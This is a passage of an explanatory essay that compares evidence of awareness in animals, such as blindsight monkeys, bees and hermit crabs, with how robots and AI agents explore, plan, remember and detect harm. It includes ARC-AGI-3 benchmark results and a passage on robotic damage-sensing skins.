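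Applying a theory of human consciousness directly to animals doesn't work well either. The evidence for global workspace theory comes from people, whose workspace sends information to systems for speech, planning, social understanding and much else. Animals lack some of these systems, and we can't tell from the theory how many a creature could lose and still be conscious. If consciousness requires all these systems, then no other animal is conscious, but if any broadcasting system is enough, then even some very simple robots are conscious.

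Birch therefore starts from a weaker assumption, which he calls the facilitation hypothesis. Other things being equal, perceiving a stimulus consciously makes a cluster of mental abilities easier to use on that stimulus than perceiving it unconsciously does. Besides verbal report, he suggests these members of the cluster:

- trace conditioning, in which a gap separates a signal from what it predicts
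- rapid reversal learning, in which a rule changes to its opposite and the learner has to catch up
- cross-modal learning, which links information from different senses.

The evidence on reversal comes from a 2018 experiment in which Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads before a target and asked them to indicate which side the target was on. Arrowheads that people couldn't see still primed a response in the direction they pointed. But only people who saw the arrowheads learned within 100 trials whether the target tended to appear on the side the arrowhead pointed to or on the opposite side. Only they changed their responses when the experimenters reversed the rule.

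A bee might have all these abilities and use them unconsciously. Birch wants researchers to test this by hiding stimuli from the animal with masks or distracting tasks. Suppose a mask stopped bees from learning across a gap, reversing a rule and linking two senses, but left delay conditioning intact, which is roughly the pattern he expects in people. That result would suggest both that the mask had kept the stimulus out of the bees' awareness and that the lost abilities depend on awareness.

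There may be an explanation that doesn't involve consciousness. A mask also weakens the brain's representation of a stimulus, and the more demanding kinds of learning may all need a stronger representation than delay conditioning does. If so, they would disappear together even in an animal that had never been conscious of anything. The human evidence is also less consistent than the method requires, since *Fishnition* mentions evidence of trace conditioning with masked signals and in patients in a vegetative state.

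The facilitation hypothesis assumes that epiphenomenalism about perception is false. Birch thinks this is reasonable, because it's hard to explain why people can report only what they consciously perceive if the experience has no effect on the report. An epiphenomenalist would say that one brain process produces both the experience and the report. They could still use Birch's cluster to identify conscious animals, provided the same process occurs in those animals. So finding the cluster in bees would support the claim that bees are conscious, but it wouldn't show that consciousness helps them.

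Cabral-Calderin and colleagues object to looking for human-like signs of consciousness. They would rather start by assuming that many animals have forms of consciousness suited to their own bodies and surroundings. This assumption may be fairer to animals very unlike us, but it gives people who doubt that bees are conscious no reason to change their minds.

### Monkeys without a visual cortex

In the 1960s, Lawrence Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex of a rhesus monkey called Helen. A year later she still seemed completely blind. Humphrey, then Weiskrantz's student, played with her and offered her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. Seven years later she could run round an arena full of obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor.

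Helen reached for food because she wanted it, whereas the thirsty patient with blindsight would not reach for a drink. If she had no visual experience, her behavior is a problem for Clark's view that conscious vision is for choosing targets. But the main evidence that she had none is her brain damage and the reports of people with similar damage. Helen also stumbled about as if in the dark when upset, which gave Humphrey a hunch that she doubted her own sight.

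Humphrey recently rewatched his films of Helen and noticed that she sometimes dithers. In one film she stops at an obstacle and leans left, then right, before going left. In another she gets ready to reach for a peanut that is slightly too far away, then holds back. He now thinks she may have had access to what she saw, and could use it to make choices, without any visual sensation. That would make her an example of what Block called superblindsight. But we would also expect dithering if Helen had poor conscious vision.

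Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig looked for something closer to a report. In 1995 they described monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain, and so had one normal and one affected half of the visual field. Allen-Hermanson (2010) sets out their two tasks in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*:

1. A light flashed in one of the four corners of a touch screen, and the monkey got a reward for touching the place. The monkeys were right more than 90% of the time, even when the light was in the affected half.
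2. On some trials no light appeared, and the monkey then had to touch a white square that stayed on the screen. When a light did appear in the affected half, the monkeys touched the white square, as if there had been no light.

Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys could locate lights they didn't consciously see. *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* reports a related test in which monkeys had to respond one way to a single light and another way to two. When one of a pair fell in the affected half of the visual field, two of the three monkeys consistently responded as if only the other light were there.

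In 2006, Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected that the monkeys may have consciously seen the lights in the first task and overlooked them in the second. The second task has a more complicated rule, which puts more load on working memory, and people absorbed in a demanding task often miss things at the edge of their vision. Allen-Hermanson accepts that the experiments don't rule this out, but he doubts that removing visual cortex would impair working memory. He also finds it odd that, on Cowey and Stoerig's interpretation, the monkeys could find unseen lights in the first task but didn't use the same ability to earn their reward in the second.

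The white square may be part of the answer. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, note that monkeys with this damage almost always look first at something conspicuous in the normal half of the visual field, and the square was there throughout the second task. They made the comparison fairer by using the same lights for both tasks and running both in the same session. Two macaques had to look towards a light in one of two positions. A light always appeared in the forced-choice task, but often none appeared in the yes-no task. When none did, the monkey had to keep its eyes still.

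Someone who is right 90% of the time in a forced choice between two positions has probably found the light on 80% of trials and guessed correctly on half of the rest. Yoshida and Isa used this reasoning to predict how often the monkeys should look at the light in the yes-no task.

| Light | Monkey | Correct in forced choice | Predicted in yes-no task | Actual in yes-no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
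| Affected half | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Affected half | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Normal half, very faint | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Normal half, very faint | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The faint lights in the normal half show that the gap isn't just due to the lights being hard to see. Excessive caution probably doesn't explain it either. When a light appeared on half of the trials, the monkeys were, if anything, too ready to respond to lights in the affected half, although this was statistically clear in only one of them. Yoshida and Isa also compared the tasks using a measure of sensitivity that allows for such bias, and the monkeys were still less sensitive in the yes-no task.

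This is much better evidence than Cowey and Stoerig's that the damage affects detecting a light more than locating it. It is less clear what the monkeys experienced. They detected lights in the affected half better than chance, so they may have been dimly aware of some of them. Yoshida and Isa compare them with the patient GY and describe his visual experience as completely abolished, but GY has sometimes reported being aware of things in his blind field. Isa's group acknowledges in *Protocol for making an animal model of “blindsight” in macaque monkeys* that nobody knows whether the monkeys' awareness is as impaired as that of patients.

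Monkeys with this damage can also learn from visual cues on the affected side. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, they searched a screen with their eyes for a hidden area, and a cue appeared when they found it. They learned where the area was even when the cue was in the affected half of their visual field. Skora's human participants, by contrast, failed to learn from masked symbols. The monkeys' cues weren't masked, so perhaps the people failed because masking left the brain too little information, and not because they were unaware of the symbols.

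The monkeys stopped searching when the cue appeared in the normal half but kept searching when it appeared in the affected half, as if they weren't sure they had found the place. Kim and Chong would expect this if the monkeys had only a vague impression of the cue, but an unconscious estimate of its reliability could have the same effect.

Researchers have recently extended this work to mice. In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (2026), mice could run to a light on one side or opt out by running to a light in the middle. The experimenters removed the primary visual cortex on the left and expected that a mouse with blindsight would then opt out whenever it could, even with a light on its right. Without the middle light, they expected it to run to the right more often when there was a light there than when there wasn't. Removing the opt-out is similar to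 telling a patient to guess. The article describes the mice's behaviour as blindsight-like, but a mouse that saw the light dimly might also prefer to opt out.

### Looking away from a star

In *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) used a cue that makes people do opposite things depending on whether they see it. They showed 36 people two treasure chests. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When people could see the star, they quickly learned to choose the opposite chest. When the experimenters flashed the star for 17 or 33 milliseconds and masked it, people said they hadn't seen it, but they chose the star's chest more often than chance and so did worse than guessing.

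Rhesus monkeys behaved the same way. They learned the rule when the star was visible, but when it was masked they were right only 43.5% of the time and didn't improve over hundreds of trials. Ben-Haim and colleagues found the same contrast with a second task and concluded that monkeys have both conscious and unconscious vision, much as people do.

The monkey has to resist its attraction to the masked star to get the reward. The driver who needs milk is in a similar position at the junction. So was the blindsight patient in Persaud and Cowey's experiment, who was asked to report the opposite of a stimulus's position and couldn't do so on his blind side. If monkeys can override an automatic response only when they are aware of what triggers it, consciousness may have the same function in them as it is thought to have in us.

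Hampton, in *Animal consciousness*, isn't convinced. People can learn complex motor skills and the rules of an artificial grammar unconsciously, so he questions why looking away from a star would require consciousness. He also denies that the experiment shows a double dissociation, which researchers use as evidence for two separate systems. A double dissociation requires two manipulations with opposite effects on two kinds of behaviour, but Ben-Haim and colleagues changed only how long the star was visible. A single visual system could produce the same results if a weak signal were enough to attract the eyes but only a strong one could support learning.

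Gutfreund (2024) thinks the argument is also circular. People's reports show that they are aware of the long cues but not the short ones. To apply this to monkeys, we have to assume that an animal that responds like a person also has the same experience, which is what the experiment was meant to establish. His article, *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, makes a similar objection to a 2020 study of crows by Andreas Nieder and colleagues.

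In one experiment, crows had to remember whether they had seen a very faint light. A coloured cue told them how to respond only after a delay, so they couldn't prepare a movement in advance. Activity in one part of the brain predicted whether a crow would respond as if there had been a light, even when the light was the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this region to a global workspace because it holds information and makes it available for later action. Gutfreund accepts that the neurons represent the crow's decision about the light, but he sees no evidence that the crow experienced anything. He thinks science will never be able to provide such evidence about animals.

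Gutfreund is right that neither experiment would persuade someone who thinks that animals might do all this without experience. But his argument would apply equally to other people if we ignored what they say, and most of us think that evidence can bear on whether a person who can't speak is conscious. Monkeys' brains are similar to ours, which makes it more likely that similar behaviour has a similar cause. This reasoning is weaker for crows and much weaker for insects.

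### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed a test that doesn't require a human-like brain. In their 2019 book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, they argue that an animal is conscious if it is capable of unlimited associative learning. By "unlimited" they mean that the animal can go on learning about an open-ended range of things during its life, although its senses and memory restrict what it can learn in practice. Such an animal can do all of the following:

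- It learns about compounds. For example, it can learn that blue together with the smell of lemon means food, although neither does alone.
- It learns about new stimuli and new actions that have no built-in importance for it.
- It learns across a gap in time, as in trace conditioning.
- It builds on what it has learned. Once blue and lemon mean food, a sound that comes before them can become a sign of food too.
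- It changes the value it gives to something when circumstances change, so it can learn to avoid blue and lemon if they start to signal danger.

Ginsburg and Jablonka think that most vertebrates, some arthropods (such as honeybees), and octopuses and their relatives meet these criteria. If so, consciousness probably evolved several times, beginning in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago.

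Ginsburg and Jablonka chose a demanding kind of learning, unlimited associative learning, because simpler kinds don't seem to need consciousness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of their book, mentions experiments in which people were conditioned to fear pictures they hadn't consciously perceived. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that a brain capable of unlimited associative learning must be able to combine features into a single object, keep information active, evaluate it, make it widely available and distinguish the animal's own movements from changes in the world. They think a system that does all this is conscious, though they don't claim that a creature has to be learning to be conscious. Someone who accepts Block's distinction will reply that most of these abilities are forms of access.

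Birch reviews the evidence on bees, the best-studied insects in this area. Honeybees can learn that a smell predicts sugar about five seconds later, but nobody has shown that they time their response to the smell, the way people in Clark and Squire's experiments learned to time their blinks. Bumblebees can judge intervals in a different task. After one sip of sugar they had to wait 6, 12 or 36 seconds for the next, and on average they started checking for it after about a third of that time. *Animal sentience* treats the honeybee result as weak evidence on its own, because bees may learn across a gap without the conscious perception that people seem to need.

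The evidence on reversal learning is stronger. When experimenters swap which of two colours signals nectar, bees learn the new rule in far fewer than 100 trials. Bumblebees seem to get better at this with repeated reversals, while honeybees seem to get worse. However, as of Birch's 2020 review, nobody had tested whether masking the colours would stop either kind of bee from learning the new rule.

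Bees can also carry information from one sense to another. Bumblebees that had learned to find food at a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred cross-shaped patterns they could see. In 2020, Cwyn Solvi and colleagues trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres by pairing one shape with sugar water and the other with something bitter. Bees that had seen the objects but not touched them spent more time on the rewarded shape when they were tested by touch in the dark. Bees that had learned by touch in the dark could later recognise the shape by sight.

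This bee experiment is the most relevant to the claim about objects. A bee that recognises a cube in the dark must have stored something about its shape that isn't tied to how a cube looks. DF couldn't match her grip to a block once it was gone, which may mean that people need conscious sight to store a shape. If they do, and if bees work in a similar way, the bees consciously saw the cubes. But DF's case doesn't establish that people need conscious sight for this, and bees may not work in a similar way, since their brains have only about a million neurons, arranged very differently from ours. It's also unclear how much people need awareness to link their senses, because experiments on this have had conflicting results.

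Lars Chittka, one of the researchers on the cube experiment, thinks bees probably have some kind of experience. But his work also gives reason to doubt that complex learning is a good sign of it. In 2017, he and Fei Peng published a computer model of the mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain most involved in learning. They based it on what was known of the real connections and didn't adjust it to produce any particular kind of learning. The same circuit that learned simple associations could also learn to respond one way to two separate smells and the opposite way to a mixture of them.

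This is a form of compound learning, the first ability on Ginsburg and Jablonka's list. They can fairly point out that the model doesn't meet their other criteria, and that they require all of them together. But if each kind of learning turns out to need only a little more circuitry of the same sort, they still have to answer the harder question of when the combination requires experience.

### Shells, shocks and hot feeders

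A hermit crab lives in an empty snail shell and prefers some kinds of shell to others. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only crabs that got shocks came out, and fewer came out of the kind of shell they preferred. Most crabs stayed in their shells. When the experimenters then offered these crabs a new shell, those that had been shocked were more likely to move in. They also approached it faster and spent less time inspecting it first.

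Elwood and Barry Magee later added the smell of a predator to the water and raised the voltage step by step. Crabs that could smell a predator were less likely to leave their shells than crabs that smelled something harmless or nothing. But among the crabs that left, the smell did not affect the voltage at which they came out.

A fixed reflex would make a crab leave any shell at the same level of shock, so the crabs' behavior is more flexible than a reflex. Rethink Priorities' *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 2*, gives this as the main reason for studying trade-offs. However, the smell of a predator may simply make crabs less willing to move, whatever else is happening to them, without their weighing the predator against the shock. Elwood and Appel's finding about the new shell is harder to explain this way, because the crabs behaved differently after the shocks had stopped.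 Even so, an unfelt change in how much a crab values its present shell would explain the finding as well as a memory of pain would.

Matilda Gibbons, Chittka and colleagues studied a similar choice in bumblebees in 2022. The bees could drink from feeders with 40% sugar or from alternatives with 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Different colours marked the two kinds of feeder. The experimenters then heated the first kind to 55°C, hot enough to be harmful. When the cool feeders were just as sweet, the bees avoided the hot ones. The less sugar the cool feeders contained, the more the bees drank from the hot ones.

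Bees used the colours to decide where to go, so the trade-off depended on what they had learned and didn't just come from heat blocking the response of nerves in their feet or mouthparts. This is close to Cabanac's experiment with the video game and the cold room, although bees can't rate their comfort. The results would also follow if the bees used a model-free learning rule, like the one that fitted the choices of Pessiglione's participants, to give each colour an unfelt value based on its sugar and heat.

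Worms make trade-offs too. In 2016, Dipon Ghosh and colleagues put *C. elegans* inside a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which can dehydrate and kill a worm, with an attractive food smell on the other side. Worms that had gone without food were more likely to cross. The mechanism is quite simple. Signals from one type of neuron raise the sensitivity of the neurons that detect the dangerous solution. Hunger weakens this effect, so a hungry worm reacts less to the danger.

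Brown and Birch think this mechanism is plausibly too simple for experience, but they conclude that trade-offs can still be evidence of feeling, depending on what kind of trade-off an animal makes and how its brain makes it. This seems right. The worm only has to turn one response up or down while the smell and the solution are both present, whereas the bee has to remember what it found at several feeders and combine information about sugar and heat before it lands. But we can't tell from the bees' behaviour alone whether their brains use a common currency, let alone whether anything feels good or bad to them.

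### A model of the insect brain

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have tried to fill this gap by looking at how insect brains are organised. In 2016 they argued that a vertebrate's midbrain, which lies well below the cortex, combines information about where things are with information about what the animal needs. This produces a model of the animal's situation in which some things matter more than others, so a hungry animal can settle on one target and one action. They based this on the work of neuroscientist Björn Merker, who thinks this midbrain system is enough for experience. Insects have no midbrain, but Barron and Klein argued that a structure called the central complex, together with other parts of the insect brain, does a similar job.

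The model is the reason for treating bees differently from worms. A hungry *C. elegans* moves more and reacts to whatever smells it meets. A hungry bee flies to a place where it found food before, before it can see or smell anything there. To do this, its brain has to connect its present need for food with a place it can't sense.

Research on fruit flies suggests how an insect's brain could assign the values. When a smell comes with sugar or a shock, neurons that release dopamine change the connections in the mushroom bodies. The smell then activates a different mix of output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance, and what the fly does depends on the balance between them. This resembles a common scale, and it could plausibly supply the values that Barron and Klein's model needs. But it also resembles the imaginary brain that runs on unfelt numbers, so it doesn't show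 that the fly feels anything.

Whether such a system feels anything depends on whether Merker is right that a midbrain can produce feeling without a cortex, and Birch thinks the evidence for this is weak. Merker's evidence came from children born with almost no cortex, who seem to recognise and enjoy being with their families. These children often have some cortex left, and they can't report their experiences. People with blindsight seem to count against Merker too, because their midbrain is intact and they still say they see nothing. Merker's defenders could reply that a midbrain might produce hunger or pain without producing sight. Birch's objection would still stand, because evidence of feeling without a cortex has to come from people who can't describe what they feel.

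Humphrey, by contrast, thinks that bees, frogs and octopuses have a global workspace and can make intelligent choices, but that only mammals and birds have sensations. One of his reasons is that nerve signals travel nearly three times as fast at 37°C as at 15°C, which would have made it easier for warm-blooded animals to sustain the loops of brain activity that he thinks produce experience. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues suggest that some insects, fish and octopuses may instead have plenty of experience but limited access.

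They can disagree this much because flexible behaviour is mainly evidence of access. Humphrey's test is whether an animal seeks out sensations for their own sake, and he doubts that octopuses do. In 2022, Chittka's laboratory reported that bumblebees on their way to food would often stop to roll small wooden balls, with no reward. One bee did it 117 times. This looks like play, but bees also have to handle unfamiliar flowers to get at the nectar, so they may have an urge to move small objects whether or not they enjoy it.

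## How do artificial systems do these three jobs?

Researchers have to infer from a bee's behaviour and anatomy how it chooses between two feeders. Engineers know more about how a robot chooses, because they wrote its program and can read the numbers it uses. They understand less about a large language model, which acquires most of its abilities in training, but they can change what it can use and see how its performance changes.

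In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose comparing machines by their "awareness", which they define as the ability to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. A robot can be aware of a mug in this sense whether or not it experiences anything. They recommend rating abilities separately, which makes sense here because a machine that is excellent at unfamiliar puzzles may be unable to pick up a cup.

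### Trying things out

In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues described a six-legged robot that could find a new way to walk after an injury. Beforehand, they had used a simulation of the intact robot to find about 13,000 gaits and to predict how fast each one would be. When a leg broke or came off, the robot searched through these gaits:

1. It tried one that promised to be fast.
2. It measured how fast it actually went.
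3. It revised its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. If a gait that relied on the broken leg went badly, the robot expected less of other gaits that relied on it.
4. It stopped when it had found a gait at least 90% as fast as the best it could expect from any other.

This took less than two minutes and didn't require identifying the damaged leg. Although none of the robot's gaits was designed for its new condition, it could choose from a long list using a clear measure of success.

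An agent that gets no reward until it has solved a problem has nothing to guide its first attempts. Engineers can give it an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A simple version is 1/√n, where n is the agent's number of visits to a situation. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent has less and less reason to return. The +2 that led a well-fed animal into an unfamiliar burrow also encouraged exploration.

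Counting visits doesn't work well with camera images, because no two are exactly alike. The agent can instead predict what it will see next and collect a bonus when the prediction is wrong. But the agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, which it will never learn to predict.

### Searching a learned model

An agent with a learned world model can compare plans before it acts, like the driver who imagines the road to the shop. It usually can't compare every plan, because with four possible actions at each step, there are more than a million ten-step plans.

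V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from over a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. An experimenter gives the robot a photograph of the result they want. The system generates many short sequences of movements, predicts the outcome of each, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the photograph, and tries variations on them. The robot carries out only the first movement of the best plan, then looks again and makes a new plan.

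Planning again after each movement matters because errors build up. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, it will get all 20 steps of a plan right only about 36% of the time.

Other agents use a world model mainly for practice. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, learned from imagined sequences of events and then acted without searching ahead. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without learning from human players. Google's Genie 4 generates 3D environments in which robots and software agents can train, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

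Language models can also reason at run time by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. A model may generate a plan, detect that it fails and try another. The trained network does not change during this process, but the text grows, and the model processes the earlier text as it continues. It can therefore use conclusions from earlier steps that were never stored in the network.

### Games without instructions

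*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI competitions, created it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has up to seven controls, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is so easy that random moves sometimes solve it, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

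The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people attempting each game. It considered a game for the final set only if at least two people finished every level on their first attempt. This is what the Foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%.

Scores depend on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an AI that matched the baseline on the first two and then got stuck would score (1 + 2)/15, or 20%.

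In the summer of 2025, before the full release, the Foundation held a competition with a few preview games. The winner, which scored 12.58%, was a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. The runner-up kept a map of the screens it had reached. Both relied on exploring as widely as possible to come across a solution. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that the rules allowed up to 96,000 moves per game, so an agent could do fairly well without understanding much.

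When the full test came out in March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April edition of the Foundation's paper puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%.

The models could apparently make out the screen. Researchers at Duke University built a harness (software that connects a model to the game) that let Opus 4.6 write code to search the record of its earlier moves. This raised its score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%. It still scored 0% on another game, so better access to earlier moves wasn't always enough.

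In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8% set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### What the model remembers between moves

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the older material when the conversation gets long. Astra's score depended on how much reasoning the testers asked for:

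| Reasoning effort | Only notes carry over | Hidden reasoning carries over too |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

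GPT-5.6 Sol also did much better when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% from its own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But we shouldn't attribute all of the gain over 7.8% to memory, because the two scores may come from different sets of games. OpenAI's report is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but an increase from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold.

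Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private writes more of its thinking in its notes, which it can still read on its next move.

These failures look more like amnesia than blindsight. Like a person with severe damage to both hippocampi, a model with the Standard harness has to rely on a notebook. The thirsty patient with blindsight wouldn't act on a glass that was there at the time, whereas Astra could see the whole screen at every move but lost its earlier thinking. The comparison with amnesia isn't exact, since training gives the model much permanent knowledge.

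With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Counting only moves favors Astra in one way, because it could reason at length before each action, while people had about 20 minutes for a whole game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished.

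Astra's notes show something like a world model. In one game it recorded "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player is carrying anything. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the guards' patrols and a third to check its predictions against what happened. The third does roughly what Gray thought the brain's comparator does. Smaller models can also work this way. A small open-source model that treats each game as a programming problem won first place in a contest that ARC Prize ran until the end of June (ARC Prize, 2026).

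It's harder to know how far this ability extends. The game format was already public, so Opus 5 and Astra could both have been trained on similar games. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on his private collection of puzzle games. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This is a little like the driver who goes straight home without the milk, because a familiar pattern brings out a familiar response. The driver still sees the junction, so this kind of mistake isn't a sign of missing awareness in people either.

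The games are also much tidier than a real road closure, because the same move in the same situation always has the same effect and every game has a definite solution. ARC Prize says that Astra's result isn't proof of human-level general intelligence.

### Learning where not to go

Many learning agents put danger and opportunity on one scale. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the agent calculates a reward prediction error:

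error = reward + (discount × value of the next situation) − value of the present situation

It then adds a fraction of the error, called the learning rate, to its old estimate.

Suppose a cleaning robot goes from a hall into a bedroom. Its value estimates are 4 for the hall and 3 for the bedroom, with a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. In the hall it hits a heavy toy, which counts as a reward of −6. The error is −6 + (0.9 × 3) − 4 = −7.3, so the hall's value falls from 4 to 3.27.

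The robot values the doorway at 3.6. On its next trip nothing happens there, but the hall beyond it is now worth less, at 3.27. The error is 0 + (0.9 × 3.27) − 3.6, or about −0.66, and the doorway's value falls to 3.53. In this way, the robot can learn to treat a place as a warning even if it has never hit anything there. Results that are better than expected raise the value of earlier places in the same way. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a similar pattern in monkeys, whose dopamine neurons fired more when a reward was better than expected and less when an expected reward didn't come.

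If the toy stayed where it was and the bedroom's value didn't change, the robot would hit it eight times before the hall's value fell below zero. Newen and Montemayor say people can learn from one injury because they feel pain. An engineer could make the robot learn as quickly by setting its learning rate to 1, and the hall's value would drop to −3.3 after a single collision. But one lucky trip would bring it back to 2.7. It might be better for the robot to learn quickly only from serious harm, though the engineer would have to specify what counts as serious.

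The engineer also has to decide what counts as harm. If the program records pressure on the robot's arm but assigns no negative reward to it, the robot can report the pressure accurately and keep crushing its arm. This resembles pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A robot can't learn how bad every danger is by experiencing it. An anomaly detector learns what readings such as a motor's current normally look like, and raises an alarm when new readings differ too much. It can therefore respond to faults that nobody anticipated.

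Choosing the threshold is difficult. A detector that checks ten readings a second and wrongly flags one normal reading in 1,000 will raise 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three flagged readings in a row would remove most of them, but would delay a real alarm by a fifth of a second. If the detector keeps updating its estimate of what is normal, it may fail to flag a bearing that wears out slowly.

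Robot arms use a similar comparison to detect collisions. The program calculates how much torque (turning force) each joint should need for the current movement. If the elbow should need 12 newton-metres and the sensor reads 19, something is probably in the way, and the arm stops or backs off. This reflex works the same way whether the arm has hit a table or a person.

A machine can detect a collision but misclassify it, as happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Investigators found that one camera had a view of her legs throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

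Of the machine failures discussed here, this one most resembles the failure of a person who lacks awareness. Some information about the woman was in the system but never reached the part that decided what the car should do, and the car made a standard response. Block would call this a failure of access. We would expect the same behaviour from a human driver who had felt a bump but had no idea that anyone was under the car.

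### Skins that detect damage

A robot arm that measures only the torque in its joints can't detect something sharp cutting its surface. In late 2025, Xinge Yu's group at City University of Hong Kong described an electronic skin that can. Its sensors turn pressure into trains of electrical pulses, somewhat as nerves do. Pulses from an ordinary touch go to the robot's central processor. If the pressure passes a set limit, the skin sends a signal directly to the motors, and the arm pulls back without waiting for the processor.

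Each patch of skin also sends a regular pulse to show that it is working. If a cut stops the pulse, the robot can identify which patch is damaged. The patches attach with magnets, so someone can replace a damaged one quickly.

In 2025, researchers at Cambridge and University College London described a soft robotic hand whose skin is a single piece of conductive gel. Electrodes at the wrist measure how current flows through the gel, and a program learned to use these measurements to tell gentle touches from heat and cuts. At the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, Eric Markvicka's group built an artificial muscle in which a puncture creates a new electrical path through the material. Current along this path heats the damaged area and seals the hole.

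The Hong Kong skin triggers a reflex, as the spinal cord does for the cook's hand. A robot with only this skin would resemble a person with a spinal injury whose foot draws back from something they can't feel. It wouldn't avoid the same sharp edge tomorrow or spare a damaged arm. Engineers could add these abilities by also sending the signal to a system that learns values. Brand's patients switched off their artificial pain when it got in the way of a job, so the robot's learning system would need to have no control over the signal.

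### From a picture to a grip

To pick up a mug, a robot needs to know where it is and how it is turned. Six numbers are enough. Three give its position (left or right, up or down, near or far) and three give its rotation about each of those directions. One common method is as follows:

1. A network marks the pixels in the camera image that belong to the mug.
2. A depth sensor measures how far away they are, and the program converts pixels into distances. If the handle is 120 pixels to the right of the image's centre and 0.5 metres away, and the camera's focal length is 600 pixels, the handle is 120 × 0.5 / 600 = 0.1 metres to the right.
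3. The program compares the image with a 3D model of the mug in many trial positions and adjusts the best match. This gives the six numbers.
4. It chooses a place for the fingers and plans a path that avoids the kettle.
5. The fingers close, and touch sensors check the grip.

Small errors in a robot's estimate of an object's rotation matter. If a mug's handle is 6 centimetres from its middle, an error of 10 degrees puts the robot's fingers about a centimetre away from the handle. If the handle is hidden behind the mug, many rotations fit the image equally well, so the robot has to look from another side.

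Touch gives a robot information about its grip that a camera viewing the scene can't. A 300-gram mug weighs about 3 newtons. To hold it with two fingers and a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 3 newtons. If the mug is wet and the friction halves, each finger needs at least 6. Some robot fingertips have a soft gel pad with a tiny camera behind it. When the mug starts to slip, the camera detects the gel stretching, and the robot tightens its grip before the mug falls.

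Many recent robots never calculate the six numbers. Instead, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" directly into movements. π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025, first puts the next step into words, such as "pick up the mug", and then generates the movements for it. This resembles Clark's division between choosing a target and working out the details, although one network does both.

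### Unfamiliar objects and rooms

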